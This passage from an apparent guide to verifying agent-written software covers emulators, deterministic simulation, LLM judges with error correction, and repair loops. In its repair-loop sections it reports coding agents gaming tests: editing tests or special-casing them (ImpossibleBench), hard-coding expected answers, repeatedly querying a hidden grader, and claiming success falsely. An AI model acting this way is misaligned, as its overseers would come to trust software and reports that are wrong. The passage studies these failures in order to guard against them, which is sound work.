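The imitation gets about a third of the retries wrong, and Leila's scenario depends on those calls, even though the overall rate looks tolerable. The team should also count the disagreements in each direction. If the imitation accepts calls that the provider refuses, faulty software can pass. The opposite error mostly wastes time on false alarms.

Suppose the team then repairs the imitation and replays 40 new retries without a disagreement. At 95 percent confidence, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 7 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 retries without a disagreement. The team also has to repeat the exercise from time to time, because vendors change their services. Even then, a vendor's test account may itself differ from the live product.

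Alchemy, which makes tools for setting up cloud systems, has automated much of this work. Its paper *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (2026) describes running the same tests on Amazon's live cloud and on Alchemy's own version of the Floci emulator. When a test passes on the live cloud and fails on the emulator, agents must fix the emulator and may not loosen the test. One test checks that a function starts sending its response before it has finished running. Floci sent nothing until the function had finished, so the test failed and an agent corrected the emulator. By August 2026, 396 of Alchemy's thousands of live tests passed on the emulator, and its agents could do most of their work there and use the real cloud only for a final check. Any difference between the two that the tests don't cover would still go unnoticed.

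Streed's *Agents Need Rails* describes a similar rule for an imitation of the database Redis. An agent wrote nearly all of the code, and Streed released it without reading every line. Whenever the documentation left a command's behaviour unclear, the rule was to run the command on real Redis and see what happened.

Some differences between an emulator and the real cloud may not be worth fixing. Mazhar and colleagues built a tool that runs tests on the real cloud if they use operations the emulator is known to get wrong, and runs the rest on the emulator. This costs much less than running every test on the real cloud.

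### Faults that a team can replay

An imitation bank still doesn't provide the dropped connection. Bugs that depend on timing are hard to find and often harder to reproduce, because messages may arrive in a different order on the next run. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024) explains a technique that deals with both problems by running all the communicating parts of a system on a single thread, so that only one thing happens at a time, and controlling every source of randomness. It works like this:

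1. The programmers route every use of the clock, random numbers, the network and the disk through replaceable parts. In production these parts connect to the real thing, and in a test they connect to a simulator. Simulated time moves only when the simulator advances it, so a 30-minute session can expire in an instant.
2. The simulator takes a number called a seed and computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from it. The same seed always gives the same sequence.
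3. The sequence determines what happens next. One number might delay a message, and another might make a disk write fail or crash a server.
4. As the run proceeds, the simulator checks the invariants, the conditions that must hold at every moment. For the payment service, one invariant is that no user's key ever has two transactions.
5. If an invariant fails, the simulator reports the seed. Running the same code with that seed repeats every event in the same order, so an agent can trace the failure to the line that caused it.

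A single reading of the real clock can break replay by making the next run diverge. A bug fix can do the same if it changes the order in which the code draws random numbers, so a team should save the failing sequence of events as well as the seed. Outside services also have to run inside the simulation, which is another reason to build imitations of them. Ordinary code works better for these imitations than a model that answers live, as in MIRAGE, because the model takes 1.5 to 3 seconds per request and may answer the same request differently next time.

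The simulated disk and network are also imitations, and they can produce only the kinds of fault that someone thought to include.

### redis-rust: adding checks one at a time

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, used this approach on two systems that its agents built. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes the first, redis-rust, as a lesson learned by trial and error. Within a few hours, Claude Code produced a server that could stand in for Redis. It compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong, including error messages that seemed reasonable but did not match those of Redis.

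The team first put a simple table of keys and values beside the server and compared the two after every operation. This caught basic errors but could not find bugs that depended on timing, so the team added deterministic simulation with injected faults. The simulation needed invariants to check. To get them, the team wrote specifications in TLA+ of how the servers copy data to one another. TLA+ is a mathematical language for describing a system's states and permitted steps.

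Merging those copies had to give the same result in any order. Random runs could not guarantee that, so the team used Kani, a tool that proves properties of code within set bounds. The team then tested clusters of one, three and five servers for linearizability, meaning that the responses could have come from a single copy of the data handling one request at a time. It also ran Redis's own compatibility tests.

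The earlier checks tested correctness but not memory use, and redis-rust still used eight times as much memory as Redis. The team discovered this only when a redis-rust cluster in staging, a rehearsal copy of production, received the same workload as a Redis cluster. Part of the cause was 4 megabytes of buffers that the server reserved at startup, a setting tuned for a narrow speed test. Once the agent could see the memory figures, it suggested and made three changes within minutes. These cut memory use by 87 percent, to about the same level as Redis.

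The project's public page, *redis-rust*, warns against production use, and its testing guide, *Verification Harness*, says the tests do not cover real network partitions or the durability of stored data, among other things. The guide also reports results from Redis's compatibility tests, which stop at the first command that the server lacks. In the file on transactions, 20 of 56 tests passed before the run stopped. The guide attributes the remaining failures to missing commands, but the tests after that point never ran, so nobody knows whether they would have passed.

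The five-server test also accepts violations of linearizability, because redis-rust guarantees only that its copies will eventually agree. This design is legitimate, but the test can't distinguish an expected delay from a bug that returns old data.

### Helix: starting with the invariants

The second system, Helix, stores streams of messages for other programs to read and is compatible with Kafka, a widely used system for the same job. The team began by specifying when a message counts as safely stored and what happens if a server crashes at each stage. The agents were not allowed to decide these questions. The team generated TLA+ specifications from the design documents and reused their invariants in the simulation, in Kani, in the monitoring of the staging system, and in a tool that explores every reachable state of a model. The team relied mostly on the simulation because a run took about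 five seconds.

The first version compiled and passed its unit tests, but the simulation found a bug that would have lost data. Helix keeps a write-ahead log, a record on disk that lets it recover messages after a crash. New entries should stay in memory until the disk confirms that it has stored them, but the agents' code deleted them before that confirmation. When the simulator made the disk write fail, Helix had nothing left to retry with and lost the messages. The agents fixed this by using copy-on-write, in which a program changes a copy and leaves the original intact. Keles and colleagues think a code reviewer might have found the bug "on a good day".

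The team required each component to pass with 500 seeds and then ran 10 million seeds across all components. A bug that appears in one run out of 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in 500 runs (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). Ten million runs would almost certainly expose it, and would probably expose a bug that appears once in a million runs. Finally, the team tested the whole system against rules such as "every acknowledged message must be consumable".

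In staging, three Helix servers handled about 10,000 messages a second of Datadog's own performance data. Sending a message took 22.2 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the existing Kafka cluster. To improve speed, an agent would propose a change and run all the simulations. The team kept the change only if the simulations passed and the system got faster. In redis-rust, one such change used the processor more efficiently but failed the linearizability test on a single server.

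People still defined both systems and their invariants, strengthened the simulations, set the performance targets and approved changes to the architecture. They also decided to reorganise Helix around a different design, after which it reached about 93 percent of the disk's peak speed. The team estimates that making the rules this explicit takes two to three times the effort of writing the code. Keles and colleagues do not report how many bugs each check found, so it is hard to say which checks justified that effort.

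Datadog's engineers consider that the checks themselves could be wrong. Helix's checks share their invariants, which increases the risk because a mistake in one invariant can pass through all of them. The engineers recommend comparing the model with telemetry from the running system. Datadog sells tools for this, but the memory problem in redis-rust shows that the advice has some merit. Telemetry can reveal a lost message too late, however, so someone also has to review the invariants beforehand. Datadog's engineers had run Kafka for more than a decade and knew what to look for. Streed observes that agents do best when a mature product already defines the correct behaviour, as both Redis and Kafka did. A team building something new would have much less information for working out the invariants.

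## Judging the runs and computing a satisfaction score

With an imitation bank and a simulator that cuts connections on demand, a team can run Leila's payment scenario thousands of times overnight. It then has to decide which runs went well.

### What code can check

Fixed assertions are enough to check the four conditions at the end of Leila's scenario. They are fast, cost little to run and give the same result every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends checks in code wherever possible, a language model where code can't do the job, and people mainly to validate the model's judgments.

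Fixed assertions work badly when many different outputs would be acceptable. One benchmark rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42 to 95 percent after Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the benchmark and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools. A rounding tolerance solves the problem for numbers, but not for the message on Leila's screen in the tunnel, which could be worded in many ways and still reassure her. StrongDM had more trouble than most teams because much of its software contained language models and might behave differently on each run. McCarthy gives this as a reason for using an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a run meets a stated standard.

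### The rubric and the evidence

The standard is written down in a rubric. An illustrative one for Leila's screen might be:

```
Question  Does the screen show Leila what she can safely do next?
PASS      The text includes both facts: the payment may already have
          gone through, and trying again cannot charge her twice.
FAIL      Either fact is missing, or the text reports a definite
          success or failure.
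UNKNOWN   The record of the run contains no screen text.
```

Anthropic suggests giving each quality its own rubric and judge, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't invent a verdict. A task is clear enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The rubric must also supply any specialist knowledge that the model lacks. Microsoft (2026) warns that a judge unfamiliar with a product will approve plausible code that uses it wrongly.

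The judge also needs the right evidence. An assistant in the software might end a conversation with "your refund has been processed" when the database contains no refund. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and studies it in public records of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which code checks the final state of the database. Among the failed airline and retail conversations, 45 to 48 percent ended with a false claim of success.

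Advani then tested whether five models could tell false successes from real ones. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included a checklist or the full task specification. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.83.

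The agent's closing message seems to matter less when the judge can read the work itself. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly added coding agents' final messages to the patches (code changes) that three judges were assessing. The share of failed patches that the judges accepted changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, with no detectable effect. For conversations, Advani's results are a good reason to put the recorded state beside the transcript and to use code to compare the two where possible.

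### Same code, different verdict

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how easily irrelevant cues sway models judging code. Two small open models and a GPT model had to choose the better answer in each of 5,352 pairs, where one answer was right and the other wrong. The tasks were writing code, repairing it and writing tests. The researchers tested twelve cues, including the order of the answers and various remarks about the first one, without changing the answers.

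One remark described the first answer as having "a confident, constructive tone" and the second as having a hesitant one. With this remark, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B mostly chose the first answer on the code-writing tasks. Its accuracy therefore rose from 61 to 93 percent when the right answer came first and fell from 44 to 8 percent when the right answer came second.

The GPT judge was steadier, but its accuracy on pairs of tests still ranged from 61 to 84 percent depending on the instructions, compared with 77 percent under neutral ones. Accuracy fell to 61 percent when the instructions included a remark that the first answer had "rich formatting and engaging trivia". The right answer always came first in the reported GPT results, so the 84 percent may reflect a stronger preference for the first answer rather than better judgement.

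Asking the judge twice would not have exposed the problem. The GPT judge repeated its verdict on 70 percent of the test pairs under neutral instructions and on 82 percent with the trivia remark, even though the remark made it less accurate. Judging a run several times still helps find borderline runs that a person should look at, and a majority vote reduces random variation, but neither corrects a mistake that the judge makes every time. To find those mistakes, people who know the product have to label a sample of runs, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compare their labels with the judge's.

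### What the average hides

McCarthy defines satisfaction as the fraction of all observed runs, through all the scenarios, that likely satisfy the user:

satisfaction score = runs judged satisfactory / all runs judged

A person should settle the "Unknown" verdicts. Leaving them out would raise the score if most of them were failures.

Suppose a team runs 100 scenarios ten times each. Leila's retry scenario charges her twice on every run, and the other 99 scenarios always pass. This service scores 99 percent, the same as one in which every scenario fails about once in a hundred runs. But the first service will overcharge every customer whose session expires between two attempts, and the team could fix that before release if it looked at the results for each scenario. A critical scenario therefore needs its own pass mark, so that passes on easy scenarios can't make up for its failures.

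A high average can also disappoint people who use the software often. If a task succeeds 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, a customer has only a 36 percent chance of doing it 20 times without a failure (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

McCarthy does not say what score is high enough for release or give an error rate for StrongDM's judge. Without the error rate, any score is hard to interpret.

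### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of good runs that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad runs that it rejects. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 runs are good, and the judge passes all of them along with half of the bad ones. Its sensitivity is 100 percent and its specificity is 50 percent. It passes 950 runs, so the team sees a satisfaction score of 95 percent when the true score is 90 percent. The software fails in 10 percent of runs, twice as often as the team believes.

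The observed rate is a mixture of good runs that the judge passes correctly and bad runs that it passes by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.95 + 0.5 − 1) / (1 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 90 percent. The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. A judge can also understate the true rate. One with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity overstates true rates below 75 percent and understates those above, where there are more good runs to reject by mistake.

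The team has to estimate both numbers from labelled runs. Suppose people label 80 good runs, all of which the judge passes, and 20 bad runs, of which it rejects ten. Twenty bad runs give only a rough estimate of the specificity, 50 percent. If it were 30 percent, the corrected rate would be 83 percent, and if it were 70 percent, the corrected rate would be 93 percent. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates and in the observed rate, which here runs from about 85 to 98 percent. An interval based only on the judge's 1,000 verdicts would run from about 94 to 96 percent and miss the true value of 90 percent.

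With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 87 to 93 percent. With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge of product recommendations whose specificity on one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

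The judge may not be worth using, because a judge saves labels only when it is accurate enough. If people labelled 100 random runs and found 90 good ones, the interval would be about 12 points wide, slightly narrower than the 13 points that the judge and its 100 calibration labels achieve together. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. None of the seven, once calibrated, gave a more precise estimate than using the human labels directly.

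### Twenty runs of one scenario

These intervals treat 1,000 runs as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the runs come from 50 scenarios repeated 20 times each, they are worth less. Repeating Leila's scenario shows how reliably the software handles Leila's scenario, but it reveals little about a scenario that nobody has written yet. A standard approximation is:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

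Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If every scenario either always passes or always fails, *r* is 1 and the 1,000 runs give only as much information as 50 independent runs. At a pass rate of 90 percent, the margin of error then grows from about two percentage points to eight. Even at *r* = 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 95 independent ones.

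*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers. The same method works for scenarios:

1. Draw 50 scenarios at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs of each one drawn.
2. Calculate the observed pass rate.
3. Draw a plausible sensitivity and specificity, given the number of labels behind each.
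4. Apply the correction formula.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

In the third step, the team should not treat 80 correct verdicts out of 80 as proof of perfect sensitivity. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing from a distribution that allows for errors absent from the sample.

### When the software changes but the judge doesn't

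Li tested whether a team that has calibrated its judge on one version can reuse the numbers for the next. The test used 35 public sets of results from mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that can run on different models. Each set contained patches for the same 250 real software issues, and the projects' own tests had already shown which patches worked. Three judges each gave verdicts on 8,743 patches after reading the issue and the patch but not the tests. Li left a fourth judge out of the main analysis because its provider stopped returning verdicts.

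The judges accepted many failed patches, with a median false-acceptance rate across the 35 sets of about 66 percent for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 40 percent for GPT-6 Sol. On the same tasks, they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands. The tests are imperfect, and when a separate model checked "failed" patches that most judges had accepted, it disputed the verdict on 23 percent of them. Adjusting for these disputes hardly changed the pattern, which suggests that better agents make mistakes that are harder to spot.

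This makes an old calibration unreliable. Suppose the judge in the earlier example, which missed half of the bad runs, misses 60 percent of the new version's. If the true rate is still 90 percent, the judge now reports 96 percent. Correcting that with the old specificity gives 92 percent, so the team sees a two-point improvement that never happened. The formula doubles the judge's extra one-point error because it divides by 0.5. For Li's judges, the typical divisor was between 0.19 and 0.38. Across 20 pairs of successive versions, correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

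Uncorrected verdicts can mislead too. One change to the agent's setup lowered the share of issues solved by 0.4 points according to the tests, but two judges reported clear gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. *GAUGE* (2026) compared judges' satisfaction scores with checkable results for 25 agents and found that the scores separated very different agents well. But most software updates are small changes, and when two agents' true pass rates differed by less than five points, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the worse one in 45 percent of pairs.

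### Recalibrating or replacing the judge

A team should recalibrate whenever it changes the judge's model, prompt or rubric, when the kinds of scenario change, and before it relies on the judge to compare a new version with the old one. Rejudging a fixed set of labelled runs is an easy way to notice that a provider has altered the model. This check can't show whether the new software's failures are more convincing, because the set contains none of them.

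For a release decision, Li recommends choosing tasks at random, labelling each with the true result of both versions, and using the judge's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. Forty tasks is a rough minimum, but detecting small differences takes far more. If two versions get different results on a quarter of tasks, detecting a five-point difference in future performance takes about 778 labelled tasks, or 613 with a fairly informative judge. With 80 coding tasks labelled, the judges narrowed the interval around the estimate by only about 5 percent.

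When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100 percent, the judge is barely better than guessing and the team should stop using it for that question. If a record contains the answer, the team should check the record from the start instead of using a judge. For example, code can look for the refund in the database, however confident the assistant sounded. Code can also check some questions that first need a person's judgement. Once a product manager has approved a message for unconfirmed payments, code can verify that Leila's screen shows it.

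But a record covers only what someone chose to check. In another part of Li's study, GPT-4o did nine points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail customer service according to database checks, but GPT-6 Sol judged GPT-4o almost 18 points better. The written policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude often did both, and the judge often cited this when rejecting conversations that had passed the database check, which didn't cover the rule. Someone has to decide whether the rule matters to the product. If it does, a script can find violations without a judge, as Li's did.

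## Running the repair loop and deciding when to stop it

Suppose the checks on the payment service show that Leila pays twice whenever her session expires between two attempts. In a team that has stopped reading code, a coding agent has to fix the fault, and nobody will read the fix. In the repair loop, the agent changes the code, the checks run again, and the agent tries again if they fail.

### One round at a time

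The version below follows Sion and April, who allowed three rounds in their experiment, and adds a final test on fresh scenarios.

```
Freeze the hidden scenarios.
Repeat for at most three rounds:
  1. Run every frozen check on the current version.
  2. If all of them pass, leave the loop.
  3. Cut each failure down to its shortest reproducible form.
  4. Send the builder the input, the observed behaviour and the
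     guarantee that it violates.
  5. The builder changes the code, or disputes the failure and
     gives a reason.
Run every frozen check once more.
If all of them pass, test the program on fresh scenarios.
Otherwise, report the violated guarantees and open disputes.
```

The third step produces a minimal counterexample. Leila's scenario has five steps, two invoices and a train tunnel, and most of this has nothing to do with the bug. The verifier removes one detail at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the failure in place, until it has something like this:

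```
Input      Pay £1 with key K. Log in again. Pay £1 with key K.
Observed   Two transactions.
Violates   G23.2 (one transaction, even after a new login).
```

The message shows the builder that the login matters and the amount does not. It leaves out the £480 invoices and the final balance of £140, so the builder can't write code that handles only those figures. It also contains no suggested fix. Sion and April argue that repairing code turns a verifier into a second builder, with the same incentive to see the code pass.

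Giving the builder even less information would protect the scenarios better, but it slows repair. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects and ran hidden tests after each request. When GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 were told only that "verification failed", they repaired 30 percent of their failures in the first round and 54 to 59 percent after eight rounds. No round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. A counterexample should help similarly, because it also gives the builder information about what went wrong.

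The same study is a good reason to run the loop after every change. Ten agents completed about 95 percent of requests taken one at a time, but only 51 percent of the chains of requests. A request that built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. Once an agent had repaired the mistake, the next request did as well as if the code had never been wrong.

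### OpenAI's million-line product

OpenAI runs a much looser loop on an internal product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that people would write no code. Five months later, Codex, the company's coding agent, had written about a million lines, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, had steered roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of employees had used the product, and Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

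An engineer describes a task in a prompt. Codex changes the code, reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents and revises until every agent reviewer approves the change. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own.

As the codebase grew, human testers became the bottleneck, so the team gave Codex access to what a tester would look at. Each change gets its own running copy of the product, with its own logs, metrics and traces. Codex can click through the pages in a browser, take screenshots, and record one video of a bug and another of the fix. Because it can read the timings, it can also handle requests such as making the service start in under 800 milliseconds. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep.

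Few checks can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", though the same policy would be irresponsible in a team that produced less. The policy suits an internal tool whose users can tell a colleague about a bug. It is riskier for a payment service, because intermittent test failures can also come from timing bugs, and such a bug could charge customers twice overnight, which is much harder to put right.

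Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including the bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but this did not scale. They then turned their preferences into mechanical rules, such as using shared helper code instead of rewriting it each time. Background agents look for violations and open small clean-up pull requests, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The team also includes repair instructions for Codex in the error messages of its automated rules. This is safe because the rules are public, so the instructions do not reveal a hidden test.

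Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, objects in her response, *Harness Engineering*, that all of these measures serve internal quality and maintainability. She says the write-up lacks "verification of functionality and behaviour" and notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The write-up does describe some checks of behaviour, since Codex reproduces bugs and tries out its fixes in the running product. But Lopopolo reports no defect rate and no hidden tests, and agents wrote the code, the tests and most of the reviews.

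Approval from agent reviewers is a weak reason to stop the loop. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code. Seven of them accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. OpenAI's reviewers may do better because they have more to look at, but Lopopolo gives no figures. Lopopolo says OpenAI doesn't yet know how the architecture of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years, or where human judgement helps most.

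### Patches that fit only the tests

Researchers built programs that repair other programs long before coding agents existed. One of them, GenProg, deleted lines and copied others from elsewhere in the same program until the tests passed. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only two of those bugs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not whether its output was correct.

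Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed their tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three bugs. When they strengthened the tests and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly, it produced no patches.

In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and a similar tool on 998 buggy programs by students in a first programming course (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*). Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one to guide the repair and one to judge it. The median patch passed all of the first set and 75 percent of the second. If a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to make it worse than better. The students' own fixes also fitted the tests too closely.

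Coding agents can read a specification, which GenProg couldn't, but they still fit their programs to the tests if the feedback makes it easy. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex a task from a real product: using an error-prone transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited. Each agent had three runs, and the failure reports included the expected answers. Codex's error scores were about a tenth of Claude's, but its programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, mostly as answers to individual recordings. Claude's programs contained none.

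For a second study, the team withheld the expected answers, added held-out recordings, told both agents about those recordings and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared. Because the team made all four changes at once, it is unclear which one was responsible, but leaving the expected answer out of a counterexample has almost no downside. The second study also showed that Codex had the better general method for finding and splitting verses, with an error of 0.085 on the held-out recordings against Claude's 0.121. The first study's scores could not have shown this, because they reflected both the agents' methods and their memorised answers.

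### When the test is wrong

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents tests that contradicted the written specification to measure how often they would cheat. The agents had instructions to follow the specification, so every pass was a violation. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of one version of the benchmark and 54 percent of another. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tests as special cases. The models tested date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

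Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the share of ordinary tasks they solved from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised their cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but somewhat lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without lowering that performance, but other shortcuts remained. Giving agents the option to stop and call a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent, although it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

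An honest builder cannot satisfy a false oracle any more than it can pass an impossible test, so the loop lets the builder dispute a failure. In Sion and April's experiment, the verifier's fullest set of tests blocked the release in 14 of 15 runs, although every final program was correct. In one run, the builder refused to change its code and correctly explained that the tests were failing because something had called them without their arguments. The researchers' test runner had a defect that made 282 tests fail on any program. With the defect corrected, the tests still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, and most of the tests that were themselves wrong required behaviour that the specification leaves open.

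A builder could also use disputes to avoid difficult work, so a person, rather than the builder, has to judge its objections by comparing each counterexample with the specification.

### Repairs that break working code

In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, one message and one repair round after each failure raised the average share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent. The same repairs raised the share of chains in which a working test broke by 3 to 9 percentage points. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a study of models repairing the code that configures cloud systems, counted 2,639 cases in which a check that had passed began to fail. Later rounds fixed only 36.6 percent of them. Each round has to run every test, because rerunning only the tests that failed last time would miss this damage.

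An agent can also write a correct program and then break it in a later revision. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) forced a small model to keep revising its solutions to 30 short programming tasks, even when they were already correct. When the model received up-to-date failure reports, 82.0 percent of the programs were correct after one revision and 67.3 percent after two, although the share that had been correct at some point had risen to 84.7 percent.

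Gao and colleagues describe the trade-off with three numbers. Let *q* be the share of programs that are correct now, α the chance that a round fixes a wrong program and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. Then:

change in *q* = (1 − *q*)α − *q*β

Another round breaks more programs than it fixes, on average, once the share of programs that are already correct, *q*, exceeds α / (α + β), where α is the share of wrong programs a round fixes and β is the share of correct programs it breaks. If a round fixes 30 percent of wrong programs and breaks 5 percent of correct ones, the threshold is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86 percent. A loop that revises only failing programs avoids most of this harm, but false alarms still send correct programs back for revision.

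A false alarm seems to do little damage when it is vague, but a detailed one can be much worse. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, the work still passed after about 98 percent of the needless repair rounds. Gao and colleagues gave a model a correct program with a failure report from an earlier, wrong version, and the model broke the program in 34 of 135 cases, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. In one task, the model had corrected a shift of 12 places to the required 4, then changed it back to 12 because of the old report. Their model was far smaller than the ones Cuadron and Gupta used, which may explain part of the difference.

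The remedy is to label every counterexample with the version of the code that produced it, and to discard it when the code changes. Gao and colleagues also saved the last passing version and returned to it whenever a revision failed. In a trial of 540 runs, these measures prevented all observed damage to correct programs, but the model also repaired fewer incorrect programs.

### How hidden tests wear out

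After the builder changes the program in response to a counterexample from a hidden test, a later pass on that test is weaker evidence. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they repeatedly reuse a holdout set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that researchers can end up fitting the holdout set even if they see only results from it, because each result influences what they try next.

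One of their arguments puts a limit on the damage by counting bits of feedback. Suppose a program written without feedback has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a misleadingly good result on the hidden set. With *k* bits of feedback there are 2^*k* possible sequences of answers, and each may lead the builder to a different program, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^*k* times as high. After 10 bits the limit is about one in a thousand. After 20 bits it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. One pass/fail list for 200 scenarios can contain 200 bits, and counterexamples contain more.

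This is a worst case. A builder that fixes the causes of its failures will do far better, but the scenarios already used in the repair loop cannot show whether it has fixed them.

Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, limits what the researcher learns from the holdout set. If a result on the training data holds up on the holdout set, the researcher learns only that it does. Otherwise, the researcher gets the holdout result with random noise added. The researcher can then use the same holdout set for a very large number of checks, provided that few of them expose overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a variant that gives only yes-or-no answers.

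Builders repair poorly when they see only an overall verdict, so a team needs two sets of scenarios. It can give the builder counterexamples from one set and keep the other sealed, releasing only the verdict. A builder that can start the sealed tests itself could tune its work to the results, which is another reason to prevent it from doing so. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that queried a hidden grader 128 times and kept the settings that scored best, which inflated its reported result.

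### Two hundred scenarios, forty failures

Suppose a team runs 200 hidden scenarios and 40 fail. The builder receives 40 counterexamples, and after two rounds all 200 scenarios pass. Whether the program is now good depends on what the repairs did:

| What the repairs fixed | Passes on the old 200 | Expected failures on 200 fresh ones |
|---|---:|---:|
| The cause of every failure | 200 | about 0 |
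| The causes behind three quarters of the failures | 200 | about 10 |
| Only the 40 cases themselves | 200 | about 40 |

All three rows have the same perfect score on the old scenarios, but their scores differ on fresh scenarios drawn in the same way as the first 200. The first row is optimistic because the original scenarios may have missed some rare causes, and a repair may have broken something that those scenarios don't cover.

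A handful of fresh scenarios is not enough, because a program that fails 5 percent of the time would often pass 20 of them but almost never pass 200. Even when a program passes all 200, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

If the fresh set exposes ten failures and the team sends them back as counterexamples, that set is used up too. Its scenarios join the old ones as regression tests, and the next attempt needs a new set. A team that expects three attempts at a release should prepare 600 fresh scenarios. Before using any of them, it can vary the details of the 40 repaired cases. For Leila, the session might expire twice, or she might log in again on a laptop. These variations are an easy way to expose a narrow patch, but they don't replace the fresh set because they all come from failures the builder already knows about.

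### When to stop and whom to call

Agents left alone often keep working for too long. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In 80 to 87 percent of those runs with a simple coding agent, it then submitted the patch it already had. Stopping once the same patch had passed twice cut the cost by 23 percent. The share of solved tasks fell by one percentage point, and the study could not rule out a loss of more than two. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

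Most of the benefit of repeated repair comes in the first few rounds. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran up to ten repair rounds with several tools and three low-cost models. The first three or four rounds brought most of the gain, and improvements fell to almost nothing soon after the fifth to seventh. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that two rounds brought most of the benefit on short programming problems. Large systems may need more, but Zhao and colleagues' results on longer searches suggest that extra rounds can also widen the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests.

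Three rounds is a reasonable default limit for the repair loop, but reaching it doesn't mean the program is good. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) argues that fixed limits and counts of passes can't reliably show whether another repair is worthwhile, and that a loop should default to a cautious decision when there is little evidence. For a live service, that usually means leaving the old version running and calling a person.

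A workable set of rules would be:

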